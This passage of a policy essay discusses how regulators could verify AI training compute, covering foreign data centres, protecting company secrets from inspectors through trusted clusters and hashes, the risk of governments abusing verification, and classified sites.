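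Foreign data centres are harder to inspect because a regulator can't enter a building in another country without that government's consent. It can make a domestic company disclose its overseas contracts, and a payment of $140 million is hard to keep out of audited accounts, but a partner abroad might pay for the chips instead. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommends that countries with national AI institutes collaborate on the technical capacity for verification. Such institutes could inspect sites for one another long before any treaty with a rival state.

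### Protecting secrets from inspectors

A hash in a chip's log reveals nothing useful about the model, but the evidence that explains the hash includes training data, code and weights. Shavit proposes that inspectors test this evidence on a computing cluster that both sides trust. Harack and colleagues suggest a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together, where agreed programs examine the files and report only whether the files comply. In the working draft, the evidence stays at the company's site and inspectors receive only hashes until they select a sample. A domestic regulator could use a locked room on the company's premises for the same purpose.

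Inspecting a whole lab exposes many more of the company's secrets. AI Frontiers argues that rival states can already steal most of them through hackers, bribed employees and departing staff. This is a weak answer to a company that is spending heavily to prevent such theft. Access to staff messages would also expose legal advice, private conversations and perhaps the names of employees who had complained to another agency. A regulator could avoid much of this by starting with computing logs and opening messages only when a particular job remains unexplained.

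Governments could also abuse the system. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could concentrate information and power, particularly if the same device that monitors chips can switch them off. They would limit verification to large-scale computing and require several parties to approve any enforcement action. A court could be one of those parties for domestic inspections.

Governments may also keep secrets in the data centres being inspected. In comments on *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, one reader objected that inspectors would never see a classified site. For domestic inspections, a legislature could solve this by giving a few inspectors security clearances. Without cleared inspectors, a company could hide an undeclared model from the regulator by training it under a classified military contract.
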